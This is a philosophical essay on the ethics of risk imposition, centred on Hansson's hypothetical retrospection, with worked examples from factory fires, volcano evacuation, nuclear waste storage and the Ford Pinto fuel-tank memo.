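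Steigleder (2012) argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and also a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. A general ban on some risks would restrict people's freedom too much, while general permission for others would damage their well-being too much. Careful driving is presumably a risk that a society must generally permit. Someone who imposes a risk that is not generally permitted needs a sufficient reason, which is close to what Hansson asks her to produce when she looks back.

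### The night shift

The factory example combined injuries and damage into a single figure. A fire had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and would do harm of 100 with the alarm (cost 1) or 20 with sprinklers (cost 10). But it also matters who suffers the harm.

Suppose that a fire would break out at night, when the building is empty, and that the owner bears all the damage. Now suppose instead that a night shift works upstairs. With only an alarm, 80 of the 100 units of harm are burns that the workers suffer on the way out, and the other 20 are damage. Sprinklers would prevent the burns. The expected losses, including the cost of the equipment, are as follows.

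| | Owner's loss | Workers' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty building, alarm | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Empty building, sprinklers | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Night shift, alarm | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Night shift, sprinklers | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 |

The totals are the same with and without the night shift, so someone who minimises expected loss buys the alarm in both cases. If the building is empty, the owner can easily defend not buying it, since he risked his own property. With a night shift, he saves an expected 9 by leaving his workers with an expected loss of 0.8. After the fire, he can still tell them that it was unlikely, though 1 in 100 is not a small risk of serious burns. His other argument, that he needed the money elsewhere, now depends on where it went. If he used it to repair dangerous machines that the same workers operate, he reduced one risk to them instead of another, but if he used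 it to enlarge his office, he left them at risk for his own benefit.

Some courts and lawyers would ask whether an average person would buy the sprinklers if she bore all the costs and received all the benefits herself, a "single owner" test that Hansson discusses. The test is useful as a warning, because something is probably wrong if people impose a risk that most would not take themselves. But an average person would hardly pay 9 more to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of losing 80, so the owner who installs only an alarm passes. Hansson considers the test too lax because some people are more cautious than average. A worker who has survived a fire might gladly pay the 9, and the owner is not entitled to decide for her just because most people would not.

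Philosophers disagree about how far someone's attitude to risk should count when others decide for her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak argues that the decision should follow her attitude, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on her behalf than she would be. If one worker's caution always prevailed, she would have a veto, which is what makes requiring actual consent unworkable. Hansson requires only a good reason to override her caution.

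The test has another fault, which Hansson does not mention. It imagines one person who bears everything, and so loses the distinction between the owner and the workers that Hansson's right against risk is meant to protect.

### Exchanging risks

Hansson solves the exemption problem by appealing to exchange. Other people may drive near me, and in return I may drive near them. He assumes that this exchange benefits everyone, and extends the idea to exchanges of different kinds of risk. Someone who does not use a car may have to put up with other people's driving in return for being allowed to heat his house with a smoky wood stove. On this view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

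He thinks hypothetical retrospection leads quite directly to this criterion because it compares courses of action that could really happen. A man hit by a car may wish that nobody had been allowed to drive in his street. But in any realistic version of that world, he could not have driven in other people's streets either. He has to compare the two arrangements as wholes, and may find that he would still choose the one in which he got hurt.

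The night workers mainly accept risk in exchange for wages. The owner may say that a job in a factory with an alarm is better for them than no job. They may answer that the proper comparison is with the same job in a factory with sprinklers. The phrase "works to her advantage" leaves open which comparison counts. Hansson's reference to realistic alternatives supports the workers if the owner could have afforded sprinklers, and the owner if the extra cost would have closed the factory.

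He could also raise their pay. An extra 2 would more than cover their expected loss and leave him 7 better off than with sprinklers. But after a fire, a badly burned woman would have received the same extra pay as a colleague who was off sick that night. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises this problem for contractualists, who judge rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. It argues that if they consider only people's prospects beforehand, they cannot explain why victims should be compensated for the harm instead of merely for the risk. An owner who told the burned woman that he had already paid her for the risk would seem callous. He could avoid this by also insuring the workers, which would cost him little more than their expected loss of 0.8.

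However, insurance cannot make up for every injury. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk causing more reparable harm than anyone could realistically repair. If the burns might need ten operations, an owner who accepted this could not defend the alarm by pointing to a policy that would pay for only two.

### People who bear the risk and gain little

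The main objection to Hansson's criterion is that many people cannot make a fair exchange. A blind woman who lives beside a main road breathes the exhaust and has to cross the traffic, but will never drive. The system may still work to her advantage, since lorries supply her shop and an ambulance can reach her. But her neighbour with two cars gains far more and runs less risk. Erman and Möller note that useful activities generally harm some individuals for whom the social good does not make up for the harm.

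Theories that treat justice as a set of rules for mutual benefit face a similar complaint. If people owe fairness only to those who can offer something in return, those who are severely ill or disabled may get none. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such theories cannot protect vulnerable people from the objection that they do not guarantee this protection. Hansson's criterion requires that a person benefit, but not that she contribute, so it can protect the woman beside the road. How well it protects her depends on how much benefit counts as enough.

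If any benefit is enough, the criterion is easiest to meet for people who are badly off. A company could put a polluting plant in a village with no other work, where people would be better off with the plant and its fumes than without it. A rich suburb would refuse the same offer. The company could truthfully say that the villagers had gained, although it chose them because they would accept so little.

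Hansson's answer depends on the word "equitable", which is missing from his 2007 summary. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) requires the system of risk-taking to be equitable as well as advantageous to the person exposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats this and adds that such a system can be required to remove, or compensate for, social inequalities caused by disease and disability. This would help the blind woman, perhaps by paying for safe crossings and taxis. The entry does not list poverty as a cause, so the villagers have to rely on the word "equitable". They could argue that a fair system would not leave them so poor that they welcomed the fumes. That is a strong argument, but it comes from a view about the fair distribution of wealth, not from the idea of exchanging risks.

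Reciprocity may also be the wrong thing to look for. The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed that people should pay for injuries that result from nonreciprocal risks, those they impose on others without facing similar ones in return. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, argues that two other considerations override reciprocity: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. He is writing about who should pay after an injury, but these considerations also apply when deciding whether to impose a risk. For example, if two neighbouring factories exposed each other to equal risks of fire that either could remove for almost nothing, neither owner could justify imposing the risk, even though it is reciprocal.

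People in the distant future cannot take part in an exchange. Erman and Möller recount an example of Parfit's in which a community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living for a century but, several centuries later, causes a catastrophe in which radiation kills thousands. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that the community wrongs these later people, and would have wronged them even without the catastrophe, as we wrong our contemporaries when we endanger them for a small benefit to ourselves. Under Hansson's criterion, the community would have to show that the policy also benefited the later people. It might cite inventions that the cheap energy made possible, but the higher standard of living would have ended long before the radiation escaped.

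## When no option can be defended in every future

The community in Parfit's example could have chosen a cleaner energy policy. Sometimes a decision-maker has no such alternative. Suppose the mayor of a town beneath a volcano learns in midwinter that there is a 1 in 20 chance of a large eruption within a month. If she evacuates the town, she expects a few frail patients to die on the journey. If she does not and the volcano erupts, hundreds of people will die. She considers leaving the frailest patients behind with volunteer nurses, but no nurse will stay. Whatever she does, she can imagine a future in which she could not defend her choice.

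The basic rule, to choose an alternative that is defensible in every branch, does not help her. Hansson foresaw such cases and added a fallback rule.

### Why every alternative may fail

Hansson points out that people almost always learn something from an accident they had thought very improbable, and can rarely say afterward that they should have acted just as they did. The precautions that would have satisfied them after the accident may be so expensive and cumbersome that they are unacceptable in the branches without an accident, which may be far more probable. A decision-maker can foresee this, so she can know before choosing that no option will be defensible in every branch.

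The point about learning is hard to reconcile with the information constraint. If the mayor learns from the eruption that ash blocks the southern road, this counts against her only when she should have found it out earlier. The point about harm is stronger because it does not depend on anything she learns later. She already knows that moving the patients will probably kill some of them and that leaving everybody in the town might kill hundreds. Hansson is cautious about whether such cases exist, and asks the reader to assume that they do "at least for the sake of argument".

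Hansson treats cases where no option can be defended in every future as a general form of moral dilemma. On a common view, someone faces a moral dilemma if none of her alternatives is morally acceptable. In Hansson's version, no alternative is acceptable in all of its possible futures, though each may be acceptable in some.

A sceptic could argue that the best option is always defensible, because each choice is judged against its alternatives. If evacuating is the least bad option, the mayor can tell the patients' families that everything else she could have done was worse, which looks like a complete defence. People who believe in moral dilemmas reply that the best act available can still wrong somebody. The families might agree that the mayor had no better choice and still think that she owed them an apology and their parents a safer journey. The dispute makes little difference to what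 she should do, because a sceptic can use the fallback rule to find the least bad alternative.

### The fallback rule

Hansson argued in a 1999 article that someone in a dilemma can still choose well by taking an option that is not morally inferior to any other. Several options may meet this condition. He applies the same idea to decisions under risk and gives the rule in symbols in a footnote.

Let *A* be the set of alternatives and *V* the set of viewpoints. The number *f(a,v)* is the degree to which alternative *a* violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint *v*. It is 0 if *a* does not violate them at all. The chooser faces a dilemma if every alternative has a score above 0 from at least one viewpoint. She should then choose an *a* such that, for every alternative *a′* in *A*,

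$$\max_{v\in V} f(a',v)\;\ge\;\max_{v\in V} f(a,v)$$

In words, she finds the highest score of each alternative and chooses the one whose highest score is lowest. An alternative's highest score comes from the branch in which it is hardest to defend. The formula uses one set of viewpoints for all the alternatives, but she judges each only in its own branches. If an alternative is defensible in every branch, its highest score is 0 and she chooses it, so the basic rule is a special case of the fallback rule.

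Suppose the mayor's highest score for evacuation is 4, for the future in which patients die on the road and the volcano stays quiet. Her highest score for staying is 9, for the future in which it erupts. Higher scores are worse, so she should evacuate. Evacuation still scores 4 even though staying was the worse option, and she may owe the patients' families help and an explanation.

Like maximin, the rule compares worst cases, but Hansson says that it uses probabilities, which standard maximin does not. The score *f(a,v)* is a moral judgement of the choice, and it should take account of the probabilities the chooser knew when she made it. Maximin forbade Jill, the doctor, to prescribe a drug that kills one patient in a million. Under Hansson's rule, she can look back after a death and tell the family that the risk was tiny and the cure otherwise certain. If she thinks this defence is good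 enough, the score is 0 even in that branch, and she may prescribe the drug.

Under Hansson's rule, the factory owner can also ignore the earthquake, which was the reason to forgo fire protection under maximin. His score in that branch is 0 because no equipment could have prevented the damage.

The formula still has the form of maximin, applied to degrees of wrongness instead of outcomes. Probabilities affect the result only if the chooser lets them affect her scores, and Hansson does not say by how much they should. If she scores each branch by how bad its outcome is, she will be following maximin without noticing.

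### Counting how often instead of how badly

Kolker and colleagues use a different fallback in their computer program. If no option is acceptable in all its branches, the program picks the option whose acceptable branches have the highest total probability. Their later paper restates this rule as choosing the option least likely to end in a branch where one has reason to reproach oneself. They cite Hansson's 2013 book for the advice to maximise acceptability in the most probable branches, but his 2007 rule does not depend on how probable the acceptable branches are.

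Their test case is a university library's computer that could use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to someone with an exam the next morning. Recommending the book breaks a data-protection rule in every branch, so the probability that this option is defensible is 0. Saying nothing is indefensible only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so that option is defensible with probability 0.3 and the program says nothing. Hansson's rule requires knowing whether breaking the data rule is worse than leaving the student to fail. If breaking the data rule is only a minor wrong, the computer should recommend the book.

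Invented scores illustrate the disagreement. Alternative A violates moral requirements to degree 1 in every branch. Alternative B violates them to degree 2 in a branch with probability 0.01, and not at all elsewhere. Hansson's rule picks A, because its highest score is 1 and B's is 2. The rule of Kolker and colleagues picks B, because B has a 99 per cent chance of ending in a defensible branch and A has none. The table adds two variations and a further rule that compares average scores.

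| B's violation (A's is always 1) | Highest score, A and B | Chance of a defensible branch, A and B | Average score, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, with probability 0.01 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.99 | 1 and 0.02 |
| 1,000, with probability 0.01 | 1 and 1,000 | 0 and 0.99 | 1 and 10 |
| 2, with probability 0.99 | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.01 | 1 and 1.98 |

Hansson's rule picks A in all three rows, and the rule of Kolker and colleagues picks B in all three. In the second row, B risks a wrong a thousand times as serious as A's, and in the third, B is almost certain to be twice as bad. Their rule only sorts branches into defensible and indefensible ones, so neither fact affects its choice, which is a serious fault. In the first row, however, most people would probably say that B is better, which looks like a counterexample to Hansson's rule.

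### Whether the score already allows for the odds

The answer depends on what the 2 means. Suppose a water engineer has promised three farmers to keep their fields dry. After heavy rain, he can open a sluice, which will certainly flood one field. If he leaves it shut, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the bank will give way and flood the other two. Counting one point for each broken promise gives the scores in the first row, and he should obviously leave the sluice shut.

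But to find Hansson's *f*, the engineer has to imagine facing the two farmers after the bank has given way, rather than count broken promises. He can tell them that this was very unlikely and that he could have prevented it only by flooding their neighbour for certain. That is a good defence, so *f* should be 0, or at least well below 1. With that score, Hansson's rule also implies that he should leave the sluice shut.

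An engineer finds a crack in a bank above a campsite, but he has promised his employer to keep such findings confidential. Warning the campers breaks that promise, a violation of degree 1 whatever happens. If he keeps quiet, there is a 1 in 100 chance that they will drown. Suppose that, looking back after the flood, he allows for the odds and still judges his silence a violation of degree 2, because he finds the small probability a poor excuse for gambling with their lives.

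In that case, the score of 0 for the other branches is wrong. If the bank holds, he took the same gamble on the same information and was lucky. He should score his silence 2 in every branch, just as a factory owner without a fire alarm was careless whether or not there was a fire. Under Hansson's rule, he should warn the campers. Kolker and colleagues' rule gives a tie, because neither alternative has a defensible branch.

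So the counterexample mixes two kinds of scoring. A score of 2 that already accounts for the odds usually applies in all of B's branches, and one that ignores them is not a value of *f*. An exception is a wrong that exists only in some branches. Some people think that a camper who drowns is wronged more than one who was only in danger, and that no defence removes the difference. If so, the engineer's score is higher in the flood branch even when it fully accounts for the odds, and the two rules really conflict. Hansson's rule seems better here, because multiplying by 0.01 a score already reduced for improbability would count the improbability twice.

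Kolker and colleagues come close to counting probability twice. In their program, a branch counts as indefensible only if another option would have avoided the violation and was less likely to lead to it. Probability therefore helps determine whether the branch is defensible, and then determines how much weight it gets. Their rule has the advantage that a chooser cannot distort the result by scoring one terrible branch too high. But she can't be sure she has allowed for the odds correctly under Hansson's rule either, because the formula doesn't specify how far to reduce a score.

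### What fixes the scale

Nobody has a unit for moral violations, and Hansson calls his own formula "admittedly somewhat overexact". But his rule uses only the order of the scores, so the objection that the numbers are arbitrary is weaker than it looks. If the mayor squared all her scores, evacuation would have 16 and staying 81, and she would still evacuate. A rule that averages scores needs more than their order. Suppose one option scores 1 in every branch, and another scores 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.8, so the second is better, but squaring the scores changes the averages to 1 and 6.4, which makes the first better.

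Hansson's rule still requires the chooser to rank every kind of wrong against the others. The mayor can do this, since leaving hundreds of people to die is plainly worse than losing a few on the road. Ranking is harder for directors who must choose between flooding a village's burial ground and leaving the village with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood. They may be unable to say that either is worse, or that the two are equally bad, and then the rule gives no result.

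His wording for dilemmas works better here than his formula does. If the directors can't rank the two wrongs, neither option is inferior to the other, so they may choose either. The formula replaces "not inferior" with "at most as bad as", which assumes that options can always be compared. It would be better to treat the formula as an illustration for cases where they can.

The rule of Kolker and colleagues needs no ranking, but its results depend entirely on where one draws the line between a small fault and none. If someone finds a small fault in every branch of every option, all the options score zero. She could still use Hansson's rule to identify the worst option.

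### Searching one option harder than another

Another difficulty is that considering an additional branch can raise an alternative's highest score but never lower it. The alternative that the chooser examines most closely therefore tends to look worst.

Suppose two options are equally good, and each branch that someone thinks of gets a score at random between 0 and 10. (No real scores behave so simply.) The expected highest score after *n* branches is

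$$\frac{10\,n}{n+1}$$

The expected maximum is 8 for an option the decision-maker has examined in four branches and 9 for one she has examined in nine. The second option has a 9 in 13 chance, or 69 per cent, of getting the higher maximum, only because she examined more of its branches.

When a town debates a new chemical plant, consultants may list what could go wrong with it but make no such list for the old plant it would replace. Hansson's requirement to describe the branches of different alternatives in the same respects helps with this, although he introduced it for another purpose. If the consultants consider a burst pipe, a drunken operator and a flood at the new plant, they should consider the same three at the old one. The town could also ask each plant's opponents to look for what could go wrong with it.

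More searching also reduces the bias. With 40 and 90 branches, the expected maxima are 9.76 and 9.89, so the gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.13. The option with 90 branches will still have the higher maximum 69 per cent of the time, but the resulting mistake is small. This depends on an upper limit to how bad a score can be. If the next branch could always be ten times worse than any before it, the maxima would never converge.

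### Imaginable disasters

One can imagine a terrible future for every option. If the mayor evacuates, an avalanche might bury the buses, or an epidemic might start in the shelters. If all such possibilities counted in full, every option would have the same highest score and the rule would be useless.

Hansson allows a low probability as an argument, so the mayor can say after the avalanche that the road had not had one in a century and that an eruption was much more likely. If this is a good defence, the avalanche adds nothing to the score of evacuating.

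She might want a fixed limit below which she could ignore a branch, but such limits have odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier, who may be a murderer or may not know what he is doing. Suppose that the marksman may shoot if the chance that he kills an innocent person is below 10 per cent, and that the chance for each skier, independently of the other, is 8 per cent. He may then shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

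$$1 - 0.92^2 = 0.154$$

so he may not shoot both with a single bullet, and it is unclear whether he may do so with two. In a hypothetical retrospection he needs no limit. He imagines answering the family of an innocent skier, and what he can tell them is the same whether he fired once or twice.

A chooser can also make any branch look negligible by describing it in more detail. If a fire has a 1 in 100 chance and is equally likely at any hour, a fire between two and three in the morning has a 1 in 2,400 chance. An owner who quotes the 1 in 2,400 figure to a burned worker is cheating. He should use the probability that a fire would injure the workers at any hour, because that is what she is complaining about.

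### How far ahead to look

The further ahead the chooser looks, the more branches there are and the worse some of them become. Hansson expected a limit to how far ahead the chooser needs to look, because branches usually differ less in value as the effects of a choice become less certain.

This is true of averages but doubtful for individual branches. If two alternatives start out equal and each year adds a random amount, as likely to be good as bad, to the difference between them, the expected difference stays at zero. But its typical size grows with the square root of time, so it is ten times as large after a hundred years as after one. Hansson tells the chooser to look for the branch in which her choice is hardest to defend, so growing uncertainty seems to give her worse branches to consider.

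Philosophers have had a similar dispute about consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. J. J. C. Smart compared the effects of an act to ripples in a pond, which die away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Lenman (2000) argued against this partly because what we do now affects who will exist later. Hájek (2024) explains in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that helping an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub may slightly delay the conception of a child. A different sperm then reaches the egg, and a different child is born. That child's descendants and everyone they meet will be different too, so the effects grow over time.

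Lenman concluded that consequentialists are clueless because they can never know which of their acts will turn out best. Hájek thinks their position is even worse. Suppose that arriving at the pub at one particular millisecond would lead to a future full of Einsteins, and arriving a millisecond later to one full of Stalins. Even if God told you this, you could not time your arrival that precisely, a problem Hájek calls clumsiness. He also doubts that there is any fact about which future would have followed if you had gone to the pub. The problem extends to every sensible moral theory, because all of them give some weight to consequences.

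Hansson's method avoids much of this. An alternative must be something the chooser can choose, so "go to the pub" is an alternative and "arrive at that millisecond" is not. Going to the pub could lead to futures with Einsteins or futures with Stalins, and helping the old lady could lead to similar ones. The method also does not require a fact about what would have happened otherwise, since the chooser asks only what she had reason to do.

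This suggests a better argument for a limited horizon than the one Hansson gives. Remote branches may differ enormously, but the chooser can't be blamed for differences she had no reason to expect. The woman who went to the pub can tell the victims of a distant tyrant only that she could not have known, but that is a sufficient defence.

### Weak evidence on both sides

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right may cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, but the evidence is the same for both hands. Hilary Greaves (2016) calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we may treat the two choices as equally likely to cause more typhoons. Lenman doubted that any principle strong enough to justify this is sound. Someone using Hansson's method can leave the dispute open, because "I had no reason to think the right hand safer"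 is a good defence even if the probabilities are undefined.

Greaves is more worried about complex cluelessness, where there is evidence on both sides and no clear way to weigh it. Suppose a minister can build a road into a remote border valley. It would save about 300 lives by getting people to hospital in time. It might also lead to a war that would kill 100,000 people, and her advisers can say only that the added chance of war is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The expected number of deaths from war is then between 100 and 1,000, so the road may either lower or raise the expected number of deaths overall.

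Some theories allow an option if it comes out best on at least one of the admissible probabilities, so the minister would be permitted either to build the road or not to build it. Andreas Mogensen (2021) worries that such theories would permit almost anything, since most choices have large and uncertain long-run effects. The same worry applies to Hansson's view that uncertainty generally widens the range of acceptable choices. Other theories count unclear probabilities against an option and would give the minister a definite answer.

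If the minister builds the road and war follows, she can say that her evidence of the danger was weak and that the road was almost certain to save lives. If she doesn't build it, she would have to tell the family of a woman who died on the way to hospital that she had decided against the road because of weak evidence that it might lead to war. The second explanation is harder to give if the chance of war was near 1 in 1,000, but not if it was near 1 in 100. So she has a reason to find out more about the risk of war before she decides. If she can't, both choices may be defensible, and she should not claim that the method has settled the matter.

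Hájek quotes Lenman's advice that anyone concerned with consequences should attend to the visible ones, and objects that considering only what would happen soon is not enough. For example, a psychopath might connect a doomsday device to a coin, so that the world ends at once if it lands heads. It is not true that billions of people would die if he did this, because the coin might land tails. A theory that considers only what *would* happen therefore misses what is wrong with his act, however short its time horizon. Hájek's preferred solution is for consequentialists to use probabilities. Hansson's method also handles the case, because the chooser considers the branch in which the coin lands heads.

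### Choices that cannot be undone

Ignorance of the distant future does not excuse a chooser from responsibility for effects they can foresee. If a government drains the only lake in which a species of fish lives, the fish will still be extinct a thousand years later in every branch that follows. Nobody can predict who will live nearby by then or whether they will care about fish, but the extinction is certain anyway. Hansson's claim that differences fade, which he made only for typical cases, therefore does not apply.

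Buried nuclear waste is another example. Plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Engineers who choose a shallow site over a deep one cannot say whom a leak would harm, but they know that a shallow site makes a leak more likely. If the waste poisons someone's well in 5,000 years, that person could fairly blame them. But nobody could expect the engineers to know that people then would dig for a mineral that has no use today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Neolithic people, who could not even have framed the important questions about how they would affect our century.

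The engineers can therefore stop looking ahead once they have no present reason to think that one site rather than the other would lead to a particular harm. They can stop almost immediately when considering the colour of the site's fence, but only once the waste is no longer dangerous when considering how deep it is buried.

An alternative with a permanent effect is not always the hardest to defend. If the deep site cost so much that the government had to close hospitals, the resulting deaths of patients would be as permanent as those of the fish, and far more certain than a leak. Waiting for better evidence can also do permanent harm. The mayor could put off her decision for a week to see whether the volcano quietens, but if it erupts on the third day, she will have chosen to leave everybody in the town.

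## Use in engineering design and technology assessment

Hansson advises risk managers to make a decision they can defend even if an accident happens. This rule suits engineers because they often know in advance what the accident would look like. An engineer who designs a storage tank can list the ways it might overflow. For each one, she can imagine defending her design to the people who were hurt.

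### Barriers, margins and records

Suppose the tank overflows only if an alarm and an automatic valve both fail, and each fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when it is needed. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, both happen together on 1 occasion in 10,000, which is exactly the limit the company has set. But both devices get their power from the same cable, which is dead 1 time in 1,000. The chance of an overflow is then

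$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

or eleven times the limit. A careful analyst would have included the cable, so the mistake does not count against numerical limits as such. Imagining the accident is a good way to find it, though, because an injured worker would soon ask why one dead cable had disabled both devices.

A numerical limit and Hansson's rule can lead to different decisions even if the calculation is right. Suppose the engineer gives each device its own cable and meets the limit. She could cheaply add a mechanical float that closes the inlet and works nine times out of ten, reducing the chance of an overflow to 1 in 100,000. The limit gives her no reason to add it, but after an overflow, "we had already met the limit" would be a poor excuse for leaving it out. She might also be able to defend failing to meet the limit, for instance if the tank supplied the only vaccine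 factory during an epidemic and she had no time to fit a second valve.

British safety law contains a similar idea. Employers must reduce many risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and the Court of Appeal held in 1949 that they may stop only when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer therefore cannot justify leaving out a cheap float just by showing that the risk is below a numerical limit.

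A safety margin is strength beyond what the calculation requires, such as building a beam to hold 20 tonnes when the heaviest expected load is 10. It protects people if the calculation is wrong or a weld is bad. Hansson observes that designers typically question some parts of a structure at a time and assume the others are reliable, since nobody can doubt everything at once. He compares this with checking a revolver and finding it empty. He might say he knows it is unloaded, but he would still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. Similarly, a designer can assume that a weld is sound while she works on the rest of the structure, but she should reconsider that assumption before people walk underneath.

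An engineer doesn't have to eliminate every possible failure she knows about, provided she has a good reason for leaving it. In hypothetical retrospection, her decision is judged by what she knew when she made it, so she should write the reason down at the time. Writing it down also helps her notice a bad reason, such as the company having already ordered the tooling.

### The Ford memo and what it covered

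The best-known written reasons of this kind are in a Ford memo of 1973, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". Ernest Grush and Carol Saunby wrote it to oppose a proposed federal rule that would limit how much fuel a car could leak when testers turned it over after a crash. Mother Jones' *11 vs burn death* (1977) reproduces the calculation:

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
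|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of changing cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

In the popular account, Ford used this calculation to decide that letting Pinto drivers burn was cheaper than fixing the fuel tank. The tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could crush it. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the article that made the car notorious, blamed a cost-benefit analysis for delaying the repair. The Spokesman-Review later described the 11 million cars as expected Pinto sales, although Ford built only about three million Pintos.

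The 12.5 million vehicles are the cars and light trucks of the whole American industry. The 180 deaths are from rollovers, not rear-end collisions. WardsAuto, correcting its earlier column, cites a 1991 study by the law professor Gary Schwartz, who found that the memo had nothing to do with what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits. The $200,000 was the regulator's estimate of what a road death cost society. The Pinto had been on sale since September 1970, so a memo from 1973 cannot explain its design.

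The popular version is partly fair, however, because Grush and Saunby added that they would expect similar results for other kinds of crash, which include rear-end collisions.

### Which parts Ford could have defended

If Grush and Saunby had imagined facing a man burned in a rollover, in a car without the $11 change, they could have defended comparing costs with benefits. Rollover fires are frequent enough across 12.5 million vehicles for the total to be fairly predictable, and Hansson accepts expected deaths as an important guide in such cases. Most of the people at risk would also have been the people who saved the money. The change would have prevented about one death and one serious burn injury for every 69,000 vehicles. Some buyers would have paid $11 for that and others would not, but nobody asked them, and children riding in the cars bore the risk without saving any money.

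Grush and Saunby would have had more trouble defending the $200,000 they assigned to each death. Most of it represented lost earnings and output, and only $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering. With the other figures unchanged, the benefits equal the costs if a death is valued at about $690,000. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation adopted a value of $9.1 million, roughly $1.7 million in 1973 money, and at that value the change would have been well worth making. Grush and Saunby could not have known what later officials would think, but they could have seen that earnings are a strange measure of what a person loses by burning to death, and shown how much the result depended on the figure. Using the regulator's figure was fair in an argument with the regulator, but it would have done little to justify the decision to the burned man.

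The number of deaths prevented was also a guess. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley 2005) notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 1983 that its fuel-system standard had reduced the death rate by 27 per cent. A later evaluation found no effect on deaths. These results cannot be used to judge people writing in 1973, but they do show how little anyone knew.

The remark about other kinds of crash is the hardest part to defend, because Ford had contrary evidence about one of them. According to the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, Ford crashed a standard Pinto backwards into a concrete wall at 21 miles per hour within months of the car's launch. The filler pipe came out of the tank, and fuel also leaked through a puncture. Harold Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the danger and that repairs would have been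 cheap. When the United States tightened its rear-impact test decades later, NHTSA found 50 to 60 per cent fewer fires after crashes. This evidence does not show that Grush and Saunby were at fault either, but it shows that one could not safely extend an expected result for rollovers to other crashes.

### The Pinto's tank

The decision to go on selling the Pinto unchanged is a better test of Hansson's rule than the memo. It is hardest to defend after a moderate-speed collision in which a passenger survives the impact and dies in the fire. Ford could have said that the car broke no rule then in force and that other small cars were no better. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashed a Datsun into a parked 1973 Pinto at 38.5 miles per hour, the Pinto's differential housing tore its tank. But a Chevrolet Vega hit by a larger car at 39.8 miles per hour also leaked, because its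 shock absorber bracket pierced the tank.

Accident statistics partly support Ford. Danley reports Schwartz's annual rates of fatal accidents with fire, which were 7.0 per million Pintos, 7.3 per million small cars in general and 6.8 per million vehicles of all kinds. For fatal rear-end collisions with fire, another Ford analysis put the rate at 2.74 for the Pinto and 2.24 for other small cars. That comparison is unreliable, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had its tank in front, and because Ford had modified the later Pintos. The number of deaths was also much smaller than people believed. *Pinto Madness* estimated at least 500, while the Center for Auto Safety, a critic of the car makers, gives NHTSA's 1978 count as 26.

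But Ford did not have these statistics when it designed the car, since they come from Pintos already on the road. It did have a crash test in which the tank leaked at a speed common in towns, and evidence that a repair might be cheap. Mother Jones mentioned a baffle costing a dollar. Ford also considered putting the tank above the axle, but this caused problems for the hatchback version. A manager could have defended rejecting that expensive change, and even keeping a dangerous tank for a few months while engineers tested a cheaper fix. I don't see how he could have defended doing nothing for years if the cheap repair worked. When Ford recalled the car in 1978, it fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal and a plastic shield. According to the Center for Auto Safety, six more people died in Pinto fires before the parts were available.

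An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide in 1980. The charge concerned Ford's failure to warn owners or repair the car before a particular crash, so the verdict did not settle whether the original design was defensible.

It is less clear who at Ford should have imagined the accident. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue that nobody decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from the routine work of separate units. If they are right, the crash testers, the stylists and the people who wrote to regulators might each have defended their own part. Hansson's rule is meant for someone making a decision, so a company that wanted to use it would need to give one person all the test reports and the authority to stop production.

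Erman and Möller summarize another paper, in which Hansson lists ten things that people settle before a decision, including who makes it, which options they consider and which consequences they count. He concludes that no way of settling them is morally neutral. In their memo, Grush and Saunby compared one design change with no change, for one kind of crash. Erman and Möller do not discuss the memo, but it is a good example, because this choice of options and consequences largely determined the result before anyone did the calculation.

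### Technologies that harm people without an accident

The short rule refers to an accident, but many technologies do harm without one. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which affects 1,000 people:

| Chemical | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rare liver cancer | Almost 0 | 5 |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

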